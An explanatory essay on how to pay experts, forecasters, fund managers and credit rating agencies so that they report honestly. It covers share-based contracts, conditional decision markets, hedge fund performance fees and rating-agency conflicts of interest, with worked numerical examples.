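The second expert now holds a negative number of shares and earns most if the project fails. Recommending the option worth 0.5 brings an expected payment of 0.045, while recommending one worth 0.1, with an honest estimate of its value, brings 0.245. An expert hired to correct an overoptimistic colleague would therefore have a strong reason to steer the firm towards its worst option.

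Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every mechanism has this problem if it lets an adviser profit from failure and must work whatever the advisers know. If the principal is a company, its advisers must not be able to short-sell its shares, that is, bet that the price will fall. Ordinary markets rely on short-sellers to correct prices that are too high, so the ban removes a useful source of criticism. Under a separate share schedule, a sceptic can still report a low value and does best by being honest, but expects to earn little. In the example above, an expert who reports 0.2 expects to earn 0.02, compared with 0.18 for one who has found an option worth 0.6.

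The firm also can't pay experts according to how much they changed its mind. Suppose it plans to launch product X and expects a value of 0.6. One expert investigates and confirms this. Another discovers that X is worth only 0.2 but that product Y is worth 0.6. The second discovery raises the firm's expected result by 0.4, while the first changes nothing. Both leave the firm with an option worth 0.6, so a rule that keeps experts honest must pay both the same on average. The firm therefore pays an expert who merely agrees with it, whereas someone who merely agrees with the current price in a prediction market can't expect to earn anything.

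Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's number of shares before the work starts, based on how much the firm would pay for the information that expert is about to obtain. A specialist in an important market would get many shares, and someone with nothing to contribute would get none. The firm then spends most on the experts it expects to provide useful information, but it has to know in advance who they are likely to be.

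The ban does not apply to an expert who cannot affect the decision. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the first expert sometimes knows which option is best, and the firm always follows any recommendation that expert makes. The second expert knows how likely each outcome is under each option. When the first expert recommends an option, the firm can safely pay the second by Brier score for forecasting that option's results, because the forecast cannot change the choice. When the first expert has nothing to recommend, the firm follows the second and must pay in shares. This suggests that a firm can get around the limit on what shares can reveal by paying one person in shares to choose and another for accuracy to describe the risks of the choice, as long as it doesn't let the second person's forecast reopen the decision.

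### A separate market for each option

Hanson proposed a different approach in 1999, called a decision market or a set of *conditional markets*. The principal opens one prediction market for each option, where people forecast what will happen if the principal takes that option. The principal then takes the option with the best forecast. Traders in that option's market are paid according to the outcome, and the principal cancels the trades in the other markets. If this worked, the principal would get forecasts for every option, including its risks, from as many people as wanted to trade.

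Each market on its own uses a strictly proper rule. But a trader can influence which market counts, and Chen and colleagues show how this rewards lying. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The last trader to arrive sees these forecasts:

| Option | Current forecast of a profit | Trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

An honest trader would lower the forecast for solar to 1/3. The company would then choose wind and cancel the solar market. The trader would have saved the company from a bad investment but would earn nothing, because the solar market was cancelled and the trader agreed with the wind forecast.

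The trader can do better by lowering the solar forecast to its honest value of 1/3 and also reporting that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, under the same version of the Brier score as in the product example. The trader loses nothing by lying about wind because the company cancels the wind market. The company ends up with the worse option, and the false forecast is never tested.

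Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, report results suggesting that manipulation may matter less in practice than the theory implies. A trader has to notice the opportunity, and a later trader may correct the false forecast before the principal acts on it. But in the example, the payment rule itself gives traders a motive to lie, even if they have no outside interest in solar power. A principal who raises the stakes to attract better traders therefore also makes the lie more profitable.

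### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues fix the markets by giving every forecast a chance of being scored. The principal looks at the forecasts and assigns each option a positive probability, usually putting most of the probability on the best one. It then draws an option at random, takes it, and divides each trader's score for that option by the probability of drawing it. A forecast for an option with probability q is scored with probability q, but its score is multiplied by 1/q. The two factors cancel, so the trader expects the same payment as if the principal had tried every option and scored every forecast.

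They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. If the assistant instead picks at random from all the questions, and gives more weight to marks on those less likely to be picked, each student's expected grade is the same as if every answer had been marked.

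Suppose the energy company takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The trader's choices now compare as follows:

| Trader's reports | Expected payment for solar | Expected payment for wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar 1/3, wind 2/5 (honest) | +0.22 | 0 | +0.22 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 (the lie) | +0.22 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

Honest forecasts now earn money, even when they reveal that solar was a bad investment, a discovery that shares cannot reward. The principal can set the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, as long as the traders know that every option will have some chance of being chosen.

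Under this scheme, the company takes what it believes to be the worse option one time in twenty. If that option is worth $10 million less, the company loses $500,000 on average to keep its forecasters honest. It must also follow through when the draw selects the worse option. Chen and colleagues note that traders may not believe it will, and if they don't, they again have an incentive to lie.

The other drawback is the size of the payments. An honest correction of the solar forecast normally earns the trader 0.67 if solar makes a loss and costs the trader 0.67 if it makes a profit. If the company chooses solar with a probability of only 0.05, it must multiply these payments by 20, to about 13.3. If one unit is $1,000, the trader has to risk $13,333 instead of $667. Cutting the probability to 0.01 would reduce the company's expected loss from bad choices to $100,000 but raise the trader's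 risk to $66,667. More options worsen this trade-off, because dividing a 5% chance equally among ten inferior options leaves 0.5% for each, so their payments must be multiplied by 200.

In this kind of market, no scoring formula can keep every trader honest unless the principal sometimes chooses at random. If the principal will never take an option, two traders who disagree only about that option face the same payments, so the same report is best for both, and at least one of them has no reason to be honest. Random choice is most useful for small decisions that a principal makes many times, such as which version of an advertisement to show, because occasionally trying the second-best version costs little. A board of directors is unlikely to agree to it for a merger.

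*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids random choice by having two experts with the same information compete for payments that sum to zero, as in the bank example. The principal takes the option with the best average forecast, and neither expert gains by steering the principal towards an option that is easy to predict. In equilibrium, the principal gets the best option and an honest forecast of its results, including the risks. Forecasts for the other options may still be wrong.

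Another rule in the same paper corrects those too. If the experts disagree about any option, the principal takes one on which they disagree. In the energy example, if one expert said that wind had no chance, the other would have a reason to report 2/5, because the company would then choose wind and pay the more accurate expert. In equilibrium the experts agree about every option and the principal takes the best one. The possibility of a test gives the experts a reason to report honestly, as random tests do in the scheme of Chen and colleagues.

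This is consistent with the ban on profiting from failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a mechanism that works even when one expert might know something nobody else does. Two experts with the same information can expose each other's mistakes, but a firm often hires a second adviser because that person knows something different.

### Paying for the research

The argument so far assumes that the expert knows the answer. If finding it takes work, the size of the share matters. An expert who gets a millionth of the profit has no reason to give bad advice, but has hardly any reason to do research either.

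Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* explains why a share is a good way to pay for work that the principal doesn't fully understand. Suppose the principal knows of one method, which has an expected output of 90 and takes effort that the worker counts as a loss of 10. The worker may know other methods that the principal doesn't. With a one-third share, the known method leaves the worker with 30 − 10 = 20. The worker will switch to another method only if it also leaves at least 20, so the worker's third must be at least 20 and the principal's two thirds at least 40.

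One third is the best share for these numbers. By the same reasoning, a quarter guarantees the principal 37.5 and a half guarantees 35. A bonus doesn't protect the principal as well. Suppose the known method always produces 90, and the principal pays 30 for any output of 50 or more. If the worker uses that method, the principal keeps 60. But a worker who finds an effortless way to produce exactly 50 will use that instead, leaving the principal with 20. Carroll proves that, when the worker can't be made to pay the principal, no contract guarantees the principal more than the best fixed share does.

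Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, applies this to an expert who does research before a decision. In his model, the principal knows only some of the research the expert could do, and payments can't fall below zero. Everyone eventually learns the true state of the world, so the principal can work out what any decision would have earned. The best guarantee comes from a *restricted-investment contract*, in which the expert picks a decision from a shortlist and receives a fraction of what it would have earned, adjusted by an amount that depends on the state.

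The shortlist reduces what the principal pays the expert. Suppose that in a strong market three products would earn 150, 120 and 100. With all three on the list, the principal can subtract 100 before calculating the expert's fraction, because the expert would get that much from the worst product without any research. If the principal leaves the worst product off the list, it can subtract 120 instead. The expert also recommends a decision from the full set, so the principal can still launch any of the three, but the payment depends on the choice from the shortlist.

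A firm that sees only the result of the option it takes can't do this. In a second paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, ask what share it should offer if it has no idea what the research will cost. Suppose the research would raise the expected profit by $1 million, and the firm offers one expert a fraction α of the gain. Two cases cause the most regret:

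- The research turns out to be free. The firm would have got it for nothing but gives away α × $1 million.
- The research costs slightly more than the expert's share. The expert doesn't do it, and the firm loses almost (1 − α) × $1 million that it could have had by paying a little more.

A larger share makes the first case worse and the second better, and the two are equally bad at one half. A firm that wants to limit its worst regret should therefore give a single adviser half of what the advice is worth. With n advisers, the same calculation gives each adviser and the firm a share of 1/(n + 1). Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment rule, including those that also reward forecasts, does as well in the worst case.

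The guarantee weakens quickly as experts are added. With nine experts, each gets 10%, the firm keeps 10%, and the firm's regret can reach 90% of the value of the information. Each expert will also refuse to do research that costs more than a tenth of its value to the group, and that fraction shrinks as the number of experts grows.

A firm that knows something about costs can do much better. If it knows that the research costs no more than 1% of what it is worth, a 10% share for one expert guarantees the firm 81% of the value. If it knows that all the experts can do the same research at the same cost, it should still give them unequal shares. Unequal shares give at least one expert enough to pay for an expensive study, which equal shares might not. In a version of the model where the research is useless unless complete, three experts should get about 35%, 18% and 12%, which reduces the worst-case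 regret from 75% to 65% of the value.

All these figures apply to the gain from advice, not to the whole profit, because a firm that would have earned $50 million anyway has no reason to share that with a consultant. But if the consultant's payment depends on the gain over what the firm expected to earn without advice, the result can fall below that level, and the consultant then owes money. A consultant who discovers that every option is bad would rather resign than report it. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this problem goes away if the firm can always do nothing and get zero. Otherwise the firm needs an adviser who can bear losses, or it has to pay a fixed fee as well, which also attracts people with no useful knowledge. This is a particular difficulty in hiring fund managers.

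### When the firm can measure only a proxy

A share gives the adviser a stake in whatever the contract measures. A firm that cares about profits over ten years may have to pay its adviser after one year, and a charity may count the people it has reached because it can't observe how much they benefited. The proof still holds in these cases, but it guarantees only that the adviser recommends the option with the best expected measurement.

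Random errors do no harm if they affect all the options equally. Suppose one failure in ten looks like a success on the day the firm pays. An option with a true chance of success p then has a measured chance of 0.1 + 0.9p, which is higher for better options, so the adviser still recommends the best one. The trouble starts when some options hide their failures better than others:

| Option | True chance of success | Failures that look like successes | Measured chance of success |
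|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10% | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 40% | 0.70 |

An adviser paid in shares of the measured result recommends option B and, under the rising price schedule, reports an expected value of 0.70. The adviser is being honest about the measurement in both answers. A larger share doesn't help, because it only increases the reward for finding options whose failures take a long time to appear.

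If the firm knows both error rates, it can correct for them by counting a recorded success as 1 and a recorded failure as −1/9 for option A and −2/3 for option B. The expected results are then 0.60 and 0.50, and the adviser goes back to recommending A. A firm that doesn't know the rates can wait longer before paying, so that more failures come to light, but the adviser then gets the money later and bears the risk of whatever else happens in the meantime. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) studies a related question, comparing how well different kinds of information serve the principal when a research contract depends on them.

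A proxy can also be useful if the company can observe it for every option before choosing one. For example, a company could show all its product designs to a panel of customers and pay experts by Brier score for predicting the panel's ratings. The experts can't affect which ratings the company sees, so the problem with conditional markets doesn't arise. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists such early measurements among the known fixes, along with random choice and scores that sum to zero. This gives the company honest forecasts of the panel's ratings, but it still has to judge how well those ratings predict sales.

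## Fund managers paid a share of profits

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds, provide a test of whether profit sharing rewards skill. Most charge a management fee of 1% to 2% of assets a year, plus a *performance fee* of 20% of any gain above a benchmark. The performance fee costs the manager nothing in a bad year, unlike the shares that Oesterheld and Conitzer recommend for advisers, which lose money when the project does. Some asset managers charge a symmetric version, which *Carrot and Stick* calls a "fulcrum" fee, that also deducts from the manager's pay when the fund falls short of its benchmark.

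Investors often see only the fund's gains and losses, because many hedge funds keep their trades secret.

### A steady record without skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, ask how much a manager with no skill could earn under these conditions. Suppose investors hand over $100 million and cash earns no interest. The manager then

1. keeps the $100 million in cash,
2. sells options that have a 10% chance of paying out, for example if share prices fall below a certain level by the end of the month, and
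3. collects $11.1 million for them, which is the fair price for a 10% chance of $111.1 million.

The fund now holds $111.1 million, exactly enough to pay the buyers. If the options expire worthless, the fund has gained 11.1%, but if they pay out, the buyers take the full $111.1 million.

| Result | Chance | Fund's gain or loss | 20% fee on gains | 20% of gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options expire | 90% | +$11.1 million | +$2.2 million | +$2.2 million |
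| Options pay out | 10% | −$100 million | $0 | −$20 million |
| Average | | $0 | +$2 million | $0 |

The trade makes no money on average, so the $2 million that the manager expects to earn comes entirely from the investors. A manager who takes more risk expects to earn more, for example $4 million with a 20% chance of ruin. A manager who bore the same share of losses as of profits would expect to earn nothing at any level of risk.

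A manager who repeats the trade every year has a 35% chance of surviving for ten years. Until the fund collapses, its record is identical to that of a skilled investor who can make 11.1% every year. In general, a manager can multiply a fund's value by any factor x with a probability of at least 1/x, without knowing how a skilled manager would do it. Foster and Young compare this to strategy-stealing, a proof technique in game theory, except that the unskilled manager copies only the results.

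They also work out an example with the usual fees, a safe interest rate of 5% and a skilled manager who beats it by 10% every year. Starting with $100 million, the skilled manager earns more than $80 million in fees over ten years, while the imitator expects to earn more than $40 million.

Some managers who do this may sincerely believe they have found a bargain. *Option Strategies* quotes a letter to investors from a real fund that had sold options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. After share prices fell sharply, the fund wrote that its entire equity appeared to be gone. We can't tell from the letter alone whether the manager was unskilled or skilled but unlucky.

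Waiting for more evidence takes too long to be useful. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider a manager who beats the market by 8% every year and an investor who thinks the manager is equally likely to be skilled or an imitator. An imitator could match that return each year with a probability of about 92.6%, so the investor needs about 38 years of unbroken success to be 95% sure the manager is skilled.

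Foster and Young's later version of the argument, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no payment rule based only on a manager's past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Any such rule that attracts skilled managers also attracts imitators. The argument assumes that managers care about expected money and have *limited liability*, meaning they can't lose more than they have set aside.

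### Why the usual remedies fall short

Many funds have a *high-water mark*, which lets the manager collect a performance fee only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The imitator still collects the fee, because the imitator's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

Investors can also postpone the bonus, for example by paying 20% of the total gain after five years. The imitator's fund has a 59% chance of lasting that long, and if it does, it will have grown by 69% and the bonus will be $13.9 million. The expected value of the bonus is therefore $8.2 million, compared with $9.6 million for annual bonuses. Postponement makes little difference because the growth in the bonus makes up for most of the added risk of never receiving it.

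A *clawback* lets investors recover bonuses if the fund later loses money. Even if it covered all five years of annual bonuses, the imitator would still expect to keep about $7.8 million. A clawback can recover no more than the manager earned from the fund, so the manager doesn't share the investors' loss. *Regulating deferred incentive pay* finds that rules that postpone bonuses can make bankers less careful. The effect depends on how much of their job is work with immediately visible results, such as winning new business.

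Requiring managers to invest their own money also fails to deter imitators who care only about their average result. An imitator who puts $10 million into the fund has a 90% chance of gaining $1.1 million on it and a 10% chance of losing it all, which averages out to about zero. The fees on everyone else's money are still profit. A cautious imitator would dislike the risk, but could reduce it by running several funds with independent bets or making an offsetting trade elsewhere.

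The remaining remedy is a penalty. To make sure the manager can pay it, investors ask for a deposit, which they hold in a safe account and keep if the fund collapses. Foster and Young show that this deters skilled managers just as much as imitators, because skilled managers could have invested the deposit themselves. With a 20% fee on gains in the $100 million fund, the two managers fare as follows:

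| Deposit | Skilled manager's gain over investing the deposit alone | Imitator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$2.2 million | +$2 million |
| $10 million | +$1.1 million | +$1 million |
| $20 million | $0 | $0 |
| $30 million | −$1.1 million | −$1 million |

A deposit of $20 million would make the manager bear a fifth of the loss, as under the symmetric share. The symmetric share therefore removes the reward for gambling, but if the manager has to guarantee it with idle cash, a skilled manager has no reason to run the fund. Noe and Young conclude that only severe personal penalties would work. Prison, for instance, would punish the imitator without tying up the skilled manager's money, but investors can't write it into a contract, and losing money on a risky trade is legal.

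Changing the fee also doesn't change the reward for attracting new investors. Lagziel and Lehrer (2015), in *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, show that this reward can lead even skilled firms to make bad investments. In their example, two firms each choose between a bond that always pays 5% and one that pays 5.1% with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. An investor will give new money to whichever firm earns more, or split it if they tie. The risky bond pays only 3.06% on average, but choosing it raises a firm's expected share of the new money by ten percentage points whatever the other firm does, so both firms choose it.

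The investor can fix this by dividing the money so that each firm's share rises linearly with its return minus the other firm's. But the right slope depends on which investments are available. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that no single rule works in every market, except one that ignores the returns.

### Seeing the positions and limiting the losses

Under Foster and Young's result, investors can still look at what a fund holds. An investor who saw that the fund held only cash and had sold a large batch of options would know that the 11.1% return came from risking ruin. Foster and Young therefore advise skilled managers to set themselves apart by revealing more about their strategies and risks.

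Seeing the positions helps only if the investor understands them. Foster and Young note that a manager could disguise the option trades. Noe and Young point out that borrowing to bet on currencies or selling insurance against bond defaults can produce the same pattern of returns. The investor must estimate how likely such positions are to fail, which may take nearly as much expertise as choosing them.

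A partial alternative is to watch the fund's value and close it before the losses become too large. *Separating Skilled and Unskilled Fund Managers by Contract Design* (Kou, 2015) argues that this can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones if the manager's own money also covers the investors' losses. Such *first-loss* contracts are common in China. Managers receive a higher fee in exchange, and *First-Loss Capital* gives 40% of profits as an example.

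Suppose, for example, that a manager puts in $10 million, investors put in $90 million, and the manager absorbs the first $10 million of any loss, at which point the investors close the fund. An imitator makes a fair bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. A win brings $1 million on the manager's own money and $3.6 million in fees, while a loss costs $10 million, so the imitator expects to lose $2.7 million. A skilled manager who reliably makes 10% earns $4.6 million, compared with $1 million from investing alone. The deposit now deters only the imitator because it stays invested and covers any loss in full.

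This holds only if the investors can get out in time. If the imitator instead sells the options from the earlier example and they wipe out the fund in a single day, the imitator still loses only $10 million. The imitator's expected gain is then $3.6 million, more than under the ordinary 20% fee. A first-loss contract without a reliable way to stop losses can make the problem worse.

*Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018) proposes making managers compete for each other's deposits. Foster and Young's argument covers contracts that pay each manager according to that manager's returns alone. If the contract instead transfers money from managers with lower returns to those with higher returns, an imitator expects to lose to a skilled rival and stays away. Like Kilgour and Gerchak's scoring rule, this judges participants against each other. It works in the model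 only if nobody can more than double the fund in one period. Without that limit, Lagziel and Lehrer prove that a skilled and an unskilled manager can bet against each other so that no contract based on their returns can separate them.

### How a 20% fee became half the profits

Performance fees can take far more than their stated share of profits, even if nobody games them. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied 5,917 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The average stated performance fee, weighted by fund size, was 19.0%. The funds made a combined profit of $228.2 billion before performance fees, after subtracting management fees and the minimum return that many funds must earn first. Managers collected $113.3 billion in performance fees, or 49.6% of that profit.

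One reason is that investors pay a fee to each fund that gains but get no fee back from those that lose. Suppose an investor has money in two funds, and one gains $20 million while the other loses $10 million. The investor has made $10 million overall but owes the successful fund $4 million, which is 40% of that overall profit.

The other reason is that people leave after losses. A high-water mark is supposed to let investors recover their losses without paying a second fee, but they lose this protection if they withdraw or the fund closes. The portfolio manager Jonathan Cornish gives the example of a $100 investment that falls to $80 before the fund closes. The investor moves the $80 to a new fund, which gains 25% and brings it back to $100. The new fund charges a fifth of the $20 gain, so the investor pays $4 in fees despite making no overall profit. In Ben-David and colleagues' data, funds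 below their high-water mark were three to four times as likely to close.

The table shows how these causes raised the effective fee:

| Included in the calculation | Fees as share of profit |
|---|---|
| Only profits that the same fund did not later lose | 19.1% |
| Losses that funds had not recovered | 34.5% |
| Fees on later-lost profits, where investors withdrew | 42.9% |
| Fees on later-lost profits, where funds closed | 48.3% |
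| Fees on later-lost profits, in funds still open | 49.6% |

In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, but still collected $4.4 billion in performance fees from the investors who had made money. Funds that lost money over their whole lives earned performance fees averaging about 0.8% of assets a year. If investors had paid the stated rate on their combined profits minus their combined losses, they would have paid about $70 billion less.

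Hedge funds usually report returns after fees, so Ben-David and colleagues had to estimate profits before fees. They found similar results under other assumptions. For private equity funds, which also typically charge 20%, they estimated an effective fee of only about 22%. Cornish argues that performance fees suit private funds better when the fees depend on results over the fund's whole life, since a manager then can't collect for a good year just before a bad one.

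These figures show that fees had little to do with lasting success, but they don't show how many hedge fund managers were imitators, because differences in luck among honest managers would produce the same kind of gap. Ben-David and colleagues found that funds making 4% a year kept about half of their profits on average, while those making more than 8% kept about a quarter.

### Forecasters who share only in successes

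Like a fund manager, a forecaster gets paid for taking risks if the principal rewards improvements to a forecast but forgives losses. Suppose the current forecast is 0.5 and the forecaster has no new information. Under Hanson's market scoring rule with the Brier score, moving the forecast to 1 earns 0.25 if the event happens and loses 0.75 if it doesn't. The forecaster expects to lose 0.25 and should leave the forecast alone. If the principal forgives losses, the same move earns 0.125 on average.

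Limited liability doesn't always have this effect. The ordinary Brier score never requires a forecaster to pay anything, yet it keeps a risk-neutral forecaster honest because a worse score always means less pay. A principal using the market scoring rule can also ensure that forecasters never owe money by adding a fixed payment large enough to cover the biggest possible loss. Like a consultant's fixed fee, however, this payment also attracts people who know nothing.

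Forecasters who state a 90% chance of success also put the risk of failure on record, whereas a fund manager can report an 11.1% gain without mentioning the 10% chance of ruin. This advantage disappears if the principal pays for the number of correct calls and lets forecasters choose what to predict. They can then predict every year that particular large banks won't fail, and will nearly always be right. As in Noe and Young's example, it could take decades to find out whether they know anything about banks.

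Rewarding successes can also be an expensive way to pay for careful work. Noe and Young describe a scientist who has a 1% chance of making a valuable discovery, but only with effort that the scientist would want £10,000 to make. A bonus of £1 million for success is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, and costs the firm £10,000 on average. A bank's risk manager might, with the same effort, prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening. The bonus for avoiding disaster must also be £1 million, because the effort raises the chance of receiving it by only one percentage point. But the bank pays it every year that nothing goes wrong, so the same effort costs 100 times as much.

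## Credit rating agencies paid by how the bonds perform

Credit rating agencies forecast defaults, which are rare, but their pay hardly depends on whether the forecasts prove right. An agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond and publishes a letter grade, from AAA for the safest bonds down to D for those in default. Bonds rated BBB or better are "investment grade", and regulators have required many institutions to hold nothing riskier. According to Hunt's *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009), three firms (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) had issued 98% of the outstanding ratings from agencies recognised by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

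The company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. Grundfest and Petrova, in *Buyer Owned and Controlled Rating Agencies*, explain that this ended in the 1970s, when photocopiers made it easy to read the ratings without paying. Rhee (2014), in *On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry*, puts the typical fee for a corporate bond at 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed. At that rate, an agency earns up to $500,000 for rating a $1 billion bond, and keeps it even if the borrower defaults years later.

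A Brier score doesn't apply directly to a letter grade because, as Hunt notes, agencies describe their grades mainly as a ranking of risks, not as probabilities. To check the grades, an investor has to count the defaults among many bonds with the same grade.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

The agencies' worst failure was in rating securities built from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell the right to the repayments in layers, with the lowest layer absorbing the first losses. Suppose the top layer of a $100 million pool is $80 million. Investors in that layer lose nothing until losses exceed $20 million, so an agency might rate it AAA. If investors accept 5% interest on the AAA layer and want 8% on the rest, an agency that lets the bank enlarge the AAA layer to $90 million saves the bank, its client, $300,000 a year in interest.

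In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities a day and later downgraded 83% of them, according to Rhee's *Incentivizing Credit Rating Agencies under the Issuer Pay Model* (2014). By 2010, Moody's and Standard & Poor's had cut to junk more than 90% of the AAA securities that banks had built from subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) in 2006 and 2007. These figures don't show how much investors lost, because a downgrade is only a change in the agency's opinion. Even so, Coffee writes in *Ratings Reform* (2011) that few disinterested observers doubt that inflated ratings played a significant part in worsening the 2008 financial crisis.

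Companies also pay for their own ratings, yet ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up better than those of complex securities, so payment by the issuer can't be the whole explanation. Grundfest and Petrova cite a British regulator's review to support the view that the conflict of interest did more damage in complex securities than in corporate debt.

Reputation may account for part of the difference. An agency that has rated corporate bonds for decades has a record to protect, but Hunt points out that it has none in a product it has never rated. Even if bad ratings of a new product hurt the agency's other business, revenue from the new product may make up for the loss. Investors may still rely on ratings of a new product if most earlier new products turned out well.

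The clients were different too. Research reviewed in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies gave more optimistic ratings to the securities of large clients who brought them more business. A bank could also rearrange the layers of a security until they earned the grade it wanted, whereas a company can't easily restructure itself to get a better rating. Mistakes about separate companies partly cancel out, but a mistake about house prices affects every mortgage security at once. In *Credit rating accuracy and incentives*, Jarrow and Xu model a market where issuers pay and find that the inaccuracy disappears as the number of rated bonds grows, which is hard to reconcile with agencies giving 30 top grades a day.

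Some of the errors may have been honest. Calomiris distinguishes inflated ratings, where the agency deliberately understates the risk, from low-quality ratings, where it measures the risk badly, and finds both in the mortgage securities. A payment rule can remove the motive to inflate ratings, but it can reduce low-quality ratings only by making better research worth the cost.

### How a client's costs affect downgrades

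Corporate ratings have this problem too. Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, so a downgrade can cost the agency's own client money. The interest rises in steps. A $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005 charged 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark rate if the company's rating was A+ or A, and 0.14 if it was A−. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but one from A to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year.

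One study followed 1,988 loans to 510 companies from 2000 to 2016 to test whether agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when a downgrade would cost it more. The average chance of a downgrade was 2.57% per quarter. When the cost was one standard deviation higher (about 0.12 percentage points of interest), that chance fell by 0.67 percentage points, or 26%. Downgrades also came about 155 days later.

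Companies that expect to do well may choose loans with steeper penalties, and agencies would then have good reason to downgrade them less often. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared different periods in the life of the same loan, after the company had agreed to the schedule, and found a larger effect of 1.43 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the agency's rating was the one that set the interest rate, and it didn't appear in loans that tie interest to accounting ratios, where a downgrade costs the client nothing directly. Among companies with the same grade, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default on a standard measure, which suggests that their grades were too generous. Each of these results could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that fits them all.

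The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged more interest where downgrades were costlier and were quicker to sell those loans. The investors who bought the loans didn't demand as much compensation for the risk.

Standard & Poor's and Moody's settled with the US government over their mortgage ratings, in 2015 and 2017 respectively, and promised to improve. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements changed how the agencies treated these loans, but their data end in 2016, so they had little time to see an effect.

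### Paying an expert who wants a particular decision

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* analyses this kind of conflict. In its example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks a forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

Suppose the kickback is $100 and the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 0.5. She pays the forecaster a fixed sum multiplied by the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 can report just over 0.5, which lowers the expected score by (0.1)² = 0.01 and brings in $100. The fixed sum must therefore be at least $10,000 to keep this forecaster honest. The closer the belief is to the threshold, the more the mayor has to pay:

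| Forecaster's belief | Sum needed to outweigh $100 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | $2,500 |
| 0.40 | $10,000 |
| 0.45 | $40,000 |
| 0.49 | $1,000,000 |

No finite payment for accuracy keeps the forecaster honest whatever the forecaster believes. Boutilier proves that the mayor must instead cancel the forecaster's interest in the decision. The mayor can pay an ordinary proper score and subtract $100 whenever she rents the hall. This deduction offsets the kickback, so even a small payment for accuracy is enough.

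A forecaster who expected the mayor to rent the hall anyway might refuse this deal. The mayor can avoid that by paying $100 extra when she chooses the park, instead of deducting $100 when she doesn't. In general, a principal who wants to be sure the expert takes part must be ready to pay as much as the expert would gain from getting their favorite decision instead of their least favorite. Experts who have little at stake or who want the same decision as the principal are therefore cheaper to hire.

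The principal also has to know what the expert stands to gain. If the mayor knows only that the kickback is between $80 and $120, she can deduct $100, which leaves the forecaster with a hidden interest of at most $20. If she also multiplies the Brier score by $2,000, the forecaster will lie only when the forecaster's belief is within 0.1 of the threshold. These lies do limited harm because the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall in that range.

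The sums are much larger for a rating agency, because defaults are rare. Suppose investors will treat a bond as top grade only if the agency puts the chance of default at 1% or less. The agency believes the chance is 3%, but it will lose $500,000 of business if it says so. Reporting 1% lowers its expected Brier score by only (0.02)² = 0.0004, so keeping the agency honest would require multiplying the score by $1.25 billion. The logarithmic rule has larger penalties for mistakes about rare events and would need a multiplier of about $38 million. But an agency that reported 1% would owe about $175 million if the bond defaulted.

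Cancelling the $500,000 would be far cheaper. A regulator could require the same fee for every grade, but much of the agency's gain from a generous rating is the client's future business, which is hard to measure.

### Several experts with interests of their own

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes ask what a principal can do if it doesn't know its experts' interests. In their example, a city asks 20 experts to estimate the chance of a severe flood. It then spends $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for each percentage point in the average forecast. It has $5 million to pay the experts and uses a version of the Brier score to set their payments.

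Suppose each expert privately gains a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends. Under the Brier score, each maximizes their expected earnings by overstating the chance of a flood by six percentage points, which leads the city to spend $6 million too much. Doubling the experts' pay halves the exaggeration, but no amount of pay eliminates it. An exaggeration lowers an expert's expected pay in proportion to the square of its size but raises the private gain in proportion to its size, so a small enough exaggeration is always profitable.

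Hiring more experts helps only if their combined financial stake doesn't grow. If the city hires 40 experts who each gain half as much per dollar as before, it overspends by $3 million. If each gains as much as before, it still overspends by $6 million. A second rating therefore gives investors little protection if the same issuer pays for both.

Wüthrich and colleagues also find that sudden jumps in the principal's decision are especially easy to exploit. For some beliefs, the decision will be wrong by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however large the budget. The line between investment grade and junk creates such a jump for any fund that can buy bonds on only one side of it. Agencies and issuers would gain less from a slightly better grade if the fund instead reduced its holdings gradually as the risk rose.

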